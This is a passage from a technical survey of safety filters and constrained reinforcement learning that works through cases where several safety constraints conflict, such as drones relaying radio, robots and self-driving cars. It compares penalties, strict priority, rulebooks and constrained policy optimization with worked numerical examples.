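Yang and He first test a single step. A drone is 450 metres from each of two radio stations, which are 200 metres apart, and must stay within 500 metres of both. It is flying directly away from the midpoint between them at 20.45 metres per second, and its task controller's command would accelerate it further. It can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared along each axis and receives a new command every half second.

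The drone starts with a joint margin of 12.027. An ordinary filter lets it accelerate, and half a second later the joint margin is −0.189, so the constraints can no longer all be met together. Each constraint could still be met alone, with a margin between 0.148 and 0.343, and each has about half the weight in the dual.

The drone now needs an acceleration of about 2.14 towards each station. To stay in range of only one, it could brake and also accelerate sideways towards that station, for a total of about 2.39 in that station's direction. But accelerating sideways towards one station takes it away from the other, so to stay in range of both it can only brake straight back, which gives about 1.95 towards each.

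Yang and He's controller considers nine commands, ranging from the ordinary filter's choice to the input with the largest current margin, and predicts the margin each would leave one step ahead. Among the commands that would leave a margin above a threshold, it picks the one closest to the filter's choice. If there are none, it picks the command that would leave the largest margin. In this case it reduces the acceleration from 2 to about 0.5, which leaves a margin of 1.462. When the drone starts at 18 metres per second, the controller changes nothing.

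The current margin gives little warning here, because it falls from 12 to about zero in half a second. With the constants Yang and He chose, the margin falls by about 1 for each metre the drone moves closer to the limit and by about 2 for each metre per second it gains. In that half second the drone covers 10 metres and gains 1 metre per second.

The drone may also be unable to stay in range even when the margin is positive. At 20.45 metres per second, it needs about 105 metres to stop but has only about 51 metres left. Even with full braking from the start, it would leave radio range about three seconds later. The results do not show this because the test covers only one step. The barrier condition assumes that the drone can brake much harder than it actually can, so the theorem's conditions do not hold even for one station.

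### Twenty paired runs

The main experiment simulates four drones that form a chain of radio links from two fixed stations to a ship. The last drone must stay within 50 metres of the ship for 30 seconds. Linked drones and stations must stay within 850 metres of each other, and the drones must stay at least 10 metres apart. Each controller ran from the same 20 starting states, with the ship at two distances.

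| | Ship at 1,097 m | Ship at 1,219 m |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed with the ordinary filter | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Runs completed with the margin-aware controller | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Commands changed per run by the margin-aware controller | 0 | 30–35 |
| Longest link with the margin-aware controller | 823 m | 840 m |

In the harder task, the margin-aware controller first intervened after 30.5 or 31 seconds. The ordinary filter ran out of permitted inputs after 32 or 32.5 seconds.

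At that moment no drone had collided or lost contact. The critical link was between 825 and 832 metres long, at least 18 metres within the limit. But the filter could no longer certify safety, because no available input satisfied the barrier conditions, which are stricter than the range limit itself. The drones might still have stayed in range by braking hard, but the runs with the ordinary filter end there, so the results do not show whether they could have. A filter on a real drone would need a rule for what to do next, for example which constraint to relax.

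The evidence is also narrow, because the 20 runs are close variations on one scenario. All the starting positions were within 2 metres of a single layout along each axis, and the starting velocities within 0.2 metres per second. Yang and He did not test other thresholds or add disturbances.

### Conditions that rule out a conflict

Control engineers call constraints compatible when one input can satisfy them all. In *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) prove that fixed lower and upper limits on each of several outputs, such as height and tilt, are compatible if the system has as many outputs as inputs and the inputs can steer each output independently.

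Suppose one output *y* must stay between 0 and 2, and the input *u* sets its rate of change. The conditions are then −α*y* ≤ *u* ≤ α(2 − *y*). This interval has width 2α, so it is never empty. With several outputs, each has its own interval, and a controller that can steer the outputs independently can choose a value from every interval at once. The theorem does not cover the robot between the vehicles because the robot's limits move towards each other.

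Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited inputs. In their example, a drone flying in a vertical plane has limits on its height and tilt but not on its thrust. The drone has only two inputs, and tilt takes up one of the two outputs, which makes it hard to limit horizontal position as well.

In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give an exact condition for constraints to be compatible, which can include input limits. They group constraints that depend on the same combination of inputs, so each group sets lower and upper bounds on one number. If the combinations are independent and the input limits allow these numbers to vary separately, the constraints are compatible exactly when no group's largest lower bound exceeds its smallest upper bound. For the robot in the aisle, the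 largest lower bound is 0.5 and the smallest upper bound is −0.2, so the constraints are incompatible.

If the constraints have independent directions and the inputs are unlimited, a solution always exists. The drone's two constraints near the radio stations had independent directions, so the conflict came entirely from the limit on its acceleration. If it could have braked at 2.2 metres per second squared instead of 2, it could have satisfied both.

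For linear systems with linear constraints, a calculation done in advance can certify that all the barrier conditions can be met together throughout a region of states, and can choose suitable constants for them. Larger constants loosen the conditions inside the safe region. However, some conflicts at the boundary remain whatever the constants are, because each constant multiplies the value of a barrier function, which is zero there.

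Testing a sample of states is not enough to certify the states between them. Mousavi, Tan and Ames give an example in which the state *x* runs from 0 to 3 and the input from 0 to 10:

| State | Input must be at least | Input must be at most |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| *x* = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.36 |
| *x* = 3 | 3 | 7 |

A permitted input exists at both ends but not in the middle. Mousavi, Tan and Ames then prove conditions under which testing the corners of a region is enough to cover its interior. For linear systems with linear constraints, a weighted average of the inputs that work at the corners also works at the state obtained by averaging the corners with the same weights.

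### Combining constraints into one barrier function

The smallest of several barrier functions is positive only when they all are, so it can replace them with a single function. This does not remove a conflict between constraints. Whatever speed the robot between the vehicles chooses, the smaller gap will soon close too fast. Taking the minimum also creates kinks where two functions are equal, and Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* that the controller's output can then jump. The smooth minimum that Wang and colleagues use avoids the kinks but excludes some safe states.

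Usevitch, Garg and Panagou (2020), in *Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions*, keep the constraints separate and prove that, under certain regularity conditions, a controller can jump between permitted inputs and still satisfy every constraint. Their result covers bounded inputs but requires that a permitted input exist.

Another option is to keep the constraints separate and let the filter adjust how fast the barrier functions may fall. Cohen, Ong and colleagues multiply the permitted rate by a variable ω, which the filter chooses along with the input. The filter then always has a solution if, at every boundary state, some input increases all the barrier functions that have reached zero.

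For the robot in the aisle, ω = 1.78 permits a speed of 0.11 metres per second. But if the vehicles keep moving, ω has to grow as the gaps shrink. When both gaps reach zero, the robot would have to move forwards at 1 metre per second or more and, at the same time, backwards at 0.6 or more. The boundary condition fails there, so adjusting ω only postpones the conflict.

Some specifications do not require every constraint to hold. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) covers specifications that combine constraints with "and" and "or", or that require only a certain number of them to hold. For example, a drone that must stay in range of any two of three radio stations has more room to fly than one that must stay in range of all three.

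### Backup manoeuvres and predictive filters

A more direct way to guarantee a common input is to start from a manoeuvre the machine can perform, such as braking hard. Ames and colleagues define *h* as the smallest safety margin the system would have at any point if it began the manoeuvre now. Under mild conditions, the manoeuvre then always satisfies the barrier inequality within the machine's input limits. If the safety margin is the smallest over all the constraints, the same manoeuvre is a fallback for all of them.

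A filter with full braking as its backup would limit the drone, 450 metres from the radio stations, to an outward speed of about 14.3 metres per second, the speed from which it can stop in 51 metres. The filter would have intervened long before the drone reached 20.45 metres per second.

The method makes the safe region smaller, because the filter rules out states from which only some other manoeuvre would work. It also needs infinitely many conditions, one for each future moment of the manoeuvre. In practice, engineers check a finite set of moments and need an extra margin or an assumption to cover the time between them.

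*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the safe region by combining several backup manoeuvres, so that a state counts as safe if at least one works. An adjustable term loosens the conditions for the other manoeuvres, but where two manoeuvres are equally good, an input may still have to satisfy several conditions. In simulations of spacecraft attitude control and station keeping, the combined region was much larger than the standard method's. The proof assumes the sampled moments are close enough together.

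A predictive safety filter makes a new plan at each step instead of relying on a fixed manoeuvre. The plan has to satisfy every constraint for several steps and end in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. If the model is accurate, the filter can fall back on its previous plan, so it needs joint feasibility only at the start. It solves a larger problem at each step, which takes more computation than Yang and He's one-step method, but their method does not require that the system can stay safe after the predicted state.

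### Getting stuck or drifting away while staying safe

A filter that always finds a permitted input can still stop the system from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot's position relative to its goal is (*x*₁, *x*₂), and two walls require *x*₁ ≥ −1 and *x*₂ ≥ −1. Its controller sets the velocity to (−2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂, −0.8*x*₁ + *x*₂). Without the walls, this would eventually bring the robot to the goal from anywhere. In the corner at (−1, −1), the velocity is (−1, −0.2), which points into both walls. The filter changes both components to zero, so the robot stays there forever. With α = 1, a robot that starts at (−0.9, −0.9) also ends up in the corner.

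Such a resting point is called an unwanted equilibrium. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026) prove in *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* that, for linear systems with linear constraints, every unwanted equilibrium lies on the boundaries of all the constraints active there. While the same constraints stay active, the system approaches those boundaries at a rate set by α, so any instability can only move the system along them. Changing α therefore does not remove the instability.

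They also give a test that can show in advance that the system will reach its goal. The test is to find a single measure of distance from the goal that shrinks under every combination of active constraints. If the test fails, the system may still reach its goal, because it can leave an unstable combination before drifting far.

In one of their examples, the system does drift away. Its two state variables change at the rates 2*x*₁ + *u* and *x*₁ + *u*, and *x*₂ must stay between −1 and 1. The original controller alone would bring both variables to zero. But at *x*₂ = −1 and *x*₁ = 1, its input would lower both, taking *x*₂ below its limit. The filter instead sets *u* = −*x*₁, which holds *x*₂ at −1 but makes *x*₁ grow at a rate equal to its own size. After ten seconds *x*₁ is above 22,000, although the system has not broken a constraint. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, 2025) proposes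 conditions under which the whole state stays bounded.

Adding a limit on *x*₁ would not solve the problem by itself. If *x*₁ may not exceed 5, then at *x*₁ = 5 and *x*₂ = −1 the new limit requires *u* ≤ −10, while the old one requires *u* ≥ −5. The drift would end at a state where no input satisfies both constraints.

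## Deciding which constraint gives way

When no available action satisfies every constraint, a safety layer cannot prevent a violation. It can still guarantee that the violation is no worse than necessary, but engineers first have to define how to rank violations by severity.

In the warehouse robot's aisle, the radio limit requires a move of *a* ≥ 0 metres east and the battery limit requires *a* ≤ −1. Staying put meets the radio limit but misses the battery limit by a metre, and moving a metre west does the reverse. A shorter move west breaks both limits, each by less than a metre.

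### Slack variables and penalties

The usual method gives each constraint a slack variable, a number *s* ≥ 0 by which the action may exceed the limit. (The slack of a barrier condition instead measures the room left.) The robot's limits become *a* ≥ −*s*₁ and *a* ≤ −1 + *s*₂. A solution now always exists, and the layer minimizes a penalty on the slack plus a penalty on changing the policy's action.

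The form of the penalty can determine whether one limit gives way or both do. Suppose the battery limit has weight 9 and the radio limit has weight 1, and ignore the cost of changing the action. Together the limits require *s*₁ + *s*₂ ≥ 1, where *s*₁ is the slack on the radio limit and *s*₂ the slack on the battery limit. A linear penalty, *s*₁ + 9*s*₂, puts all the slack on the radio limit, so the robot moves a full metre west and keeps enough charge. A quadratic penalty, *s*₁² + 9*s*₂², splits the slack between them, so the robot moves only 0.9 metres and breaks the radio limit by 0.9 and the battery limit by 0.1.

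A quadratic penalty also allows small violations when there is no conflict. Suppose the only limit is *a* ≤ 1, the policy proposes 3, and the layer minimizes ½(*a* − 3)² plus a penalty on the slack *s*. With a penalty of *ws*², the layer exceeds the limit by 2/(1 + 2*w*), which is about 0.01 when *w* is 100 and never reaches zero. With a linear penalty of *ws*, it returns exactly 1 as long as *w* is at least 2, the constraint's multiplier in the program without slack. But the multiplier depends on the proposal, so if the policy proposes 30, *w* has to be at least 29.

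### Whether a large weight can replace a ranking

Suppose option X breaks rule A by 1, and option Y breaks the less important rule B by 5. The choice depends on the weights:

| Scheme | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 4 and 1 | 4 | 5 | X |
| Weights 6 and 1 | 6 | 5 | Y |
| Strict priority | A broken by 1 | A not broken | Y |

Strict priority compares the options on constraint A and looks at constraint B only to break a tie. It is also called lexicographic ordering, because a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only when their first letters match.

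No fixed weight reproduces strict priority if violations of B have no upper limit. Whatever weight *w* an engineer gives to A, X will beat any option that breaks B by more than *w*, even though X breaks A. Tiny violations of A cause the same problem. If X broke A by only 0.001, a weight of 6 would give it a cost of 0.006, and X would win.

With a finite number of options, a large enough weight on A does give A priority over B. Let *R* be the largest difference between any two options in how far they break B, and let *δ* be the smallest nonzero difference in how far they break A. Any weight above *R*/*δ* is enough, because an option that does better on A then gains more than *R* in the total and can lose at most *R* on B. If two options tie on A, the one that breaks B less has the better total. In the example, *R* is 5 and *δ* is 1, so any weight above 5 makes Y the choice.

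Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) note in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that in general no single score of any form can reproduce strict priority. Suppose violations can take any value. For each possible violation of A, the score would have to differ between breaking B by 0 and breaking it by 1, and those two scores would bound an interval. Because A takes priority over B, the intervals for different violations of A could not overlap, so each would contain a different rational number. This is impossible because there are more real numbers, and therefore more possible violations of A, than rational numbers.

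Equivalent weights exist in special cases, such as some linear problems. In the robot's aisle, a linear penalty gives the battery strict priority whenever the battery weight is above the radio weight, because reducing the violation of one limit by a metre always increases the violation of the other by exactly a metre.

Halder and colleagues work on minimum-violation planning, which searches for the trajectory that least violates a set of ranked rules. Their planner for self-driving cars rounds each violation to one of a finite set of levels. It then combines the levels into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. With ten levels per rule, X would score 10 and Y would score 05, so Y is preferred because its score is lower. The actual planner uses binary digits and levels of unequal width. An ordinary solver can minimize the combined number, but violations that round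 to the same level count as equal.

### Widely separated weights on the road

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving controller that relies on large weights. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), with weights from 10⁸ down to 1. It plans the next three seconds ten times a second. Only the physical limits on speed, acceleration and steering are hard constraints, and even collision avoidance has slack. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that the weights push violations towards the lower tiers but don't enforce strict priority.

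The controller uses quadratic penalties because they make the solver more reliable, but these penalties also lead the controller to tolerate small violations of important rules. It relaxed the collision constraint on 2.5% of steps and the road-edge constraint on 4.9%, but relaxed the speed limit, which is in a lower tier, on only 1.6%. These figures count relaxations of simplified constraints inside the planner, not actual collisions.

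All the constraints in a tier share one slack variable at each time step. This keeps the program small, but it can mean that a second violation adds no penalty. Suppose the required distance from another vehicle is 3 metres and the plan comes within 2.9. The controller measures this shortfall in squared metres, as 9 − 8.41 = 0.59. The road-edge constraint is in the same tier but is measured in metres, so the vehicle can also exceed that limit by 0.59 metres without increasing the penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest dividing each constraint by its threshold to remove the mismatch in units. A second violation would still add no penalty unless it was larger than the first.

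They tested the controller in simulation on 150 scenarios recorded from real traffic. Its average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was within 0.04 percentage points of a replay of the human driver. But compliance was 2.9 points lower for staying off non-traversable surfaces and 2.3 points lower for speed limits, mainly in scenarios where the controller's path differed most from the human's.

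The median solve took 28 milliseconds, but the longest took 5.74 seconds, far more than the 100 milliseconds between plans. A time limit reduced the longest to 104 milliseconds. The solver then stopped early on 11.9% of solves, and the solutions from those solves may not have the smallest possible penalty.

### Minimizing one violation at a time

The direct way to get strict priority is to solve a sequence of programs:

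1. Find the smallest possible violation of the most important constraint.
2. Keep that violation fixed and minimize the violation of the next constraint.
3. Continue down the ranking, then choose the remaining action closest to the policy's proposal.

Suppose the robot's motor limits it to 2 metres in either direction, and the battery limit ranks above the radio limit. The battery limit leaves moves of 1 to 2 metres west, and the radio limit then narrows these to the 1-metre move. If the radio limit ranks higher, the robot stays where it is.

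Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, call the set of actions left after this process the prioritized intersection. They prove that every action in it satisfies the top constraint. They also prove that it equals the ordinary set of permitted actions when the constraints are compatible, so the ranking has an effect only when constraints conflict.

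They also state that some action always remains if the top constraint can be met. Their proof uses only the fact that a violation cannot fall below zero, which is not quite enough. If the top constraint is *a* > 0 and the next is *a* ≤ 0, a smaller positive *a* always violates the second constraint less, so there is no best action. The result does hold for the linear constraints that their solver handles.

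The solver adds a small term, *ρ*² times the squared size of the solution, so that each problem has only one solution. Arnström and Garofalo say that a small enough term leaves the minimum violation unchanged, but by their formula for the slack, the term changes it slightly. With *ρ* = 0.01 and a slack weight of 1, a single requirement that *z* ≥ 1 gives *z* ≈ 0.9999, a small violation even though nothing conflicts with the requirement.

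The solver was faster than two existing ones for every mix of equations and inequalities, especially when most constraints were inequalities. Each mix had 1,000 random problems with 50 variables and ten priority levels. In a simulated steering task with six levels, the solver finished within the controller's 10-millisecond cycle, although more conflicts slowed it down.

Strict priority can make the output jump. Suppose A has priority over B. A requires *ka* ≤ 0, where *k* describes how strongly the action affects A, and B requires *a* ≥ 1. When *k* is 0, A doesn't restrict the action, so the layer chooses *a* = 1. When *k* is 0.001, A requires *a* ≤ 0, so the layer drops the action to 0 to prevent a violation of 0.001. A linear penalty with weights of 100 for A and 1 for B would leave the action at 1, because the penalty for breaking A is 0.1 and the penalty for breaking B would be 1. Jumps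 strain motors, and the main theorem for control barrier functions doesn't cover controllers whose output jumps.

Minimizing the violation at each moment doesn't always minimize it over a whole journey. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a sign that restricts overtaking. A planner with a short horizon predicts no violation until the car is near the sign. By then there may be too little room to finish the manoeuvre or drop back, so some violation is unavoidable. A planner with a longer horizon would not have started to overtake.

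### Rulebooks and incomparable rules

Strict priority needs a complete ranking, which engineers may be unable to justify. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy developed a more flexible scheme in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule assigns every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, such as the time spent above the speed limit or the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook can rank one rule above another, give them equal rank, or leave them incomparable.

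Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* does better. Censi and colleagues prove that these comparisons never form a cycle in which each outcome beats the next. If the ranking is complete, higher-ranked rules take strict priority over lower-ranked ones.

In one of their examples, a car can take four paths when it meets an obstacle:

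| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| *b* | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| *c* | no | yes | no | second longest |
| *d* | no | yes | no | longest |

Avoiding a blockage ranks highest and path length lowest, and the rules on lanes and clearance are not ranked against each other. Path *b* then beats *a*, and *c* beats both *d* and *a*. But *b* does better on lanes and *c* on clearance, so the rulebook ranks neither path above the other. Path *b* wins if engineers rank lanes above clearance, and *c* wins if they do the reverse.

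Censi and colleagues prove that engineers can refine a rulebook without reversing any of its strict preferences by adding a priority between two rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule below all the others. A new rule higher up could overturn earlier decisions.

The table compares the schemes. For the two penalties, it assumes linear constraints and an objective that grows with the square of the change to the action. In other problems, such as choosing which side of an obstacle to pass, the action can jump under any of the schemes.

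| | Linear penalty | Quadratic penalty | Strict priority | Rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | no violation if the constraints are compatible and the weights large enough | a solution exists, but small violations remain | no rule can do better unless a more important one does worse | no available option is better under the rulebook |
| Output | continuous | continuous | can jump | can jump |
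| Programs per step | one | one | one per level | one per level, once the ranking is complete |
| Effect of changing units | changes the trade-off | changes the trade-off | none with one rule per level | none unless rules are merged |
| Engineers supply | weights | weights | a complete ranking | a partial ranking and a way to settle the rest |

A change of units can easily reverse a weighted choice. If engineers measured B in centimetres instead of metres, option Y's violation would become 500, and the choice under weights of 6 and 1 would switch to X.

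Ranking rules is difficult even for specialists. Arnström and Garofalo rank avoiding collisions above staying on the road in their introduction, but in their steering experiment they rank staying on the road above avoiding any of three obstacles. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, presents its rankings only as reference baselines, because different driving situations call for different priorities.

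### Acceptable levels of risk

Strict priority has another weakness when outcomes are uncertain. The probability of a collision is rarely exactly zero, so two options rarely tie on the top rule, and a tiny reduction in collision risk outweighs all the lower rules. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) solves this by giving each rule a risk measure and a threshold. Only risk above the threshold counts, so all options below it tie on that rule and can be compared on the next one.

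Wongpiromsarn illustrates this with a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Some might take braking as a sign that they can cross. The probability that someone steps out is 0.1% if the car keeps its speed, 1% if it slows gently and 2% if it brakes hard. The numbers are invented for the example. The severity of a collision is the square of the car's speed on impact.

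| Manoeuvre | Expected severity | Worst-case severity | Lane deviation | Obstruction of traffic | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.225 | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 1.75 | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move over 1 metre | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding collisions ranks highest, followed by lane keeping, and the last two rules are not ranked against each other. Keeping speed is best if a 0.1% chance of collision is acceptable. Otherwise, the car should stop or, if a deviation of 1 metre is acceptable, move over. Slowing gently can also be best if a worst-case severity of up to 200 is acceptable and leaving the lane is not, even though its expected severity is almost eight times that of keeping speed. The rules are ranked the same way in every case, so the risk measures and thresholds matter as much as the order of the rules.

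*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an algorithm for cases where only a simulator can evaluate the risks. It divides the possible manoeuvres into boxes and tests one manoeuvre from each. It then uses a limit on how fast the risk can change to discard boxes that cannot contain the best manoeuvre. If time runs out, it returns the best manoeuvre found so far, with a bound at each level of the rulebook on how much better another could be.

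In the test, a car had to merge between two others. The rules, in order of priority, concerned collisions, forcing the rear car to brake, following distance and comfort. Risk under each of the first three rules was averaged over the worst 5% or 10% of 200 simulated traffic responses. The starting manoeuvre exceeded the braking threshold by 0.28 metres per second squared and the comfort threshold by 0.6. In about 50 milliseconds and 370 risk evaluations, the algorithm found a manoeuvre that exceeded only the comfort threshold, by 0.40.

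The 50 milliseconds exclude the simulations, so the result does not show that the whole method runs in real time. Wongpiromsarn also used random pairs of manoeuvres to estimate the limits on how fast the risks can change, and the bounds are only as reliable as those estimates.

### Weights that follow urgency

A fixed ranking is little help when all the constraints are of the same kind, such as keeping clear of several neighbours. Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems*, rank them by urgency instead. Their filter prevents interceptor missiles from hitting each other on the way to different targets. Their proof covers each pair separately, so the conditions for several neighbours can conflict. The filter then allows slack, with a linear penalty and a weight for each neighbour of

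*w* = *w*₀ + *k*₁/distance + *k*₂/(time to closest approach),

where *w*₀, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. (A small number added to each denominator prevents division by zero.) The intention is that the filter relaxes the conditions for distant neighbours first. Autenrieb and Spiller acknowledge that a relaxed condition loses its guarantee.

Their formulas can produce the opposite order because the slack is not measured in units of acceleration. For a neighbour approaching head-on at a given speed, the effect of an acceleration on the condition grows with the square of the distance. Suppose one neighbour approaches from 50 metres ahead and another from 500 metres behind, at the same closing speed, and the missile cannot satisfy both conditions. The nearer neighbour's weight is at most 10 times larger, but each unit of missing acceleration adds 100 times as much slack for the farther one. Relaxing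 the nearer neighbour's condition therefore adds at most a tenth of the penalty for the same missing acceleration. Engineers could fix this by dividing each condition by the size of its coefficients, as Yang and He do for their joint-feasibility margin.

The published simulation would not reveal the problem. In its single scenario, with three missiles and three targets, two missiles collided after 6.43 seconds without the filter and none did with it. The third missile stayed well clear of the others, so the filter probably never had to choose between neighbours.

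### Refusing to rank, and stopping instead

Engineers could also refuse to rank hard constraints and make the machine stop when they conflict. A ranking lets the machine break a constraint whenever it detects a conflict, even one caused by a faulty sensor or an overcautious model. Yang and He's filter, for example, ran out of permitted inputs while the drones were still in range. A stop is easier to test than every combination of relaxed constraints. Relaxing constraints can also hide a design error, because the machine keeps running, although Hajieghrary and colleagues reduce this risk by logging how far each rule is relaxed in every cycle.

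The main objection to stopping is that it is also an action and may break a constraint. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a full stop obstructs traffic, and the hard braking makes pedestrians more likely to step into the road. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop at all. Censi and colleagues leave infeasibility out of their rulebooks because sometimes every outcome is bad and the machine still has to act.

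Stopping is a common fallback when it satisfies every hard constraint, and engineers then don't need a ranking. For software agents, the equivalent is often blocking a tool call. When stopping would break a hard constraint, always stopping still implies a ranking, with the constraints it breaks at the bottom. For the warehouse robot in its aisle, stopping puts the radio constraint above the battery constraint.

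## Updating a policy that exceeds several cost limits

Safety layers and priority rules correct one action at a time. Training can change the policy so that it outputs fewer actions that need correcting. Constraints can also conflict during training, because an update that lowers one cost may raise another.

### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning problem in which each step produces costs as well as a reward. A cost might be 1 for each collision, or the energy used. The policy π has to keep the expected total of every cost *i* within a limit *d*ᵢ:

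*J*ᵢ(π) = E[*C*ᵢ(0) + γ*C*ᵢ(1) + γ²*C*ᵢ(2) + …] ≤ *d*ᵢ,

where *C*ᵢ(*t*) is the cost at step *t* and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet all the limits.

A limit on expected cost is weaker than a hard constraint because it applies to an average. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to collect apples and avoid bombs in runs of 15 steps. Each bomb cost 1 and the limit was 0.1, so a policy that hit one bomb every ten runs would meet it. Discounting weakens the guarantee further in long runs. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

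### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues' method, constrained policy optimization, improves the policy in small steps. Let *x* be the change in the policy's parameters, *g* the gradient of the reward, *b*ᵢ the gradient of cost *i*, and *c*ᵢ the amount by which that cost exceeds its limit (negative if it is below). Each update approximately solves

maximize *g* · *x* subject to *c*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ · *x* ≤ 0 for every *i*, and ½*x*ᵀ*Hx* ≤ δ.

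The matrix *H* measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's choice of actions. The last condition, called the trust region, keeps the update small enough for the linear approximations to be useful.

This program allows any number of costs, and a numerical solver can find the multipliers, but the closed-form solution covers only one cost. A single limit is either active or inactive, so the formula computes the solution for both cases and selects the correct one. With *m* limits there can be 2ᵐ cases, the same difficulty that arises when a safety layer corrects an action.

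The recovery step also assumes one cost. If no update in the trust region meets the limit, the method ignores the reward and takes the largest allowed step that lowers the cost:

*x* = −√(2δ / *b*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*b*) *H*⁻¹*b*.

The formula contains one gradient, *b*, so it doesn't settle what to do when several costs are too high.

Each experiment had a single cost limit, and the method kept the cost close to it during training, even for a simulated humanoid. Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound that covers every cost at once, but it applies to the exact update, before the linear approximation. After an update, cost *i* exceeds its limit by at most √(2δ)γεᵢ/(1 − γ)², where εᵢ is the largest expected change in that cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. With the experiments' settings of γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, this is about 5,600 times εᵢ. The limits were between 0.1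 and 10, so the bound gives little practical assurance.

Recent work often still describes the update with only one cost, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) does. *CSPO* summarizes C-TRPO, a 2025 method that builds the cost limit into the shape of the trust region. When the policy is unsafe, C-TRPO switches to a step that only lowers the cost.

### When lowering one cost raises another

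Suppose a delivery robot's policy has two parameters, its average speed and how much its speed varies. The robot exceeds one limit on time spent driving too fast and another on time spent driving too slowly. Raising the average speed by one unit adds 4 to the first cost and takes 1 off the second. Raising the variation by one unit adds 1 to both. The gradients are therefore (4, 1) and (−1, 1). If the trust region is a circle of radius 1, the possible recovery steps include these:

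| Aim of the step | Change in parameters | Time too fast | Time too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower time too fast | (−0.97, −0.24) | −4.12 | **+0.73** |
| Lower time too slow | (0.71, −0.71) | **+2.12** | −1.41 |
| Lower the sum of the two | (−0.83, −0.55) | −3.88 | **+0.28** |
| Lower both by the same amount | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |

The single-cost recovery formula gives either the first or the second step. Lim and Yoo (2026) report in *LOCU* that the original implementation of constrained policy optimization adds the gradients of all the exceeded costs, producing the third step. That step still increases the time spent too slow because the larger gradient dominates the sum. The last step leaves the average speed unchanged and reduces the variation. It moves in the opposite direction to the shortest weighted average of the gradients, 0.2 × (4, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (0, 1).

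Cost gradients that point the same way cause a different problem, because their penalties add up. Many training methods are Lagrangian, meaning they multiply each cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The weight rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while it is below. Suppose each unit of extra speed adds 2 to a robot's reward and 1 to its speeding cost, and the weight is 1. The net effect is +1, so the robot speeds up. If engineers add two near-copies of the speeding limit with the same weight, the net effect becomes −1 and the robot slows down. The weights may eventually adjust, but until then the policy is overcautious.

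Another option is to correct the update for one limit after another. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) takes a step that raises the reward and then moves to the nearest update that meets the limit. Lim and Yoo show that with several limits, the result can depend on the order of the corrections. For example, if the update is (1, 1) and the limits are *x*₁ ≤ 0 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 0, correcting for *x*₁ ≤ 0 first gives (0, 1) and then (−0.5, 0.5). The reverse order gives (0, 0), the nearest update that meets both limits.

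### Correcting any one cost at each update

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, show that correcting one cost at a time can nevertheless work in the long run. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It estimates every expected cost under the current policy.
2. If all the costs are within their limits plus a small tolerance, it saves the policy and takes a step that raises the reward.
3. Otherwise, it picks any cost that is too high and takes a step that lowers it, ignoring the reward and the other costs.

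At the end, the method returns one of the saved policies at random. For the delivery robot, one step for each cost together reduce the time spent going too fast by 2.00 and the time spent going too slow by 0.69, although each step alone increases one of these times.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Xu and colleagues prove that the returned policy's shortfall in reward and its excess over every limit both shrink in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of updates. Reducing both tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many updates. The proof requires accurate cost estimates, but it holds however many costs are too high at once, because the best permitted policy keeps every cost within its limit and so does better than the current policy on whichever excessive cost the algorithm picks. A small enough correction to that cost therefore moves the current policy closer to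 the best permitted one on average.

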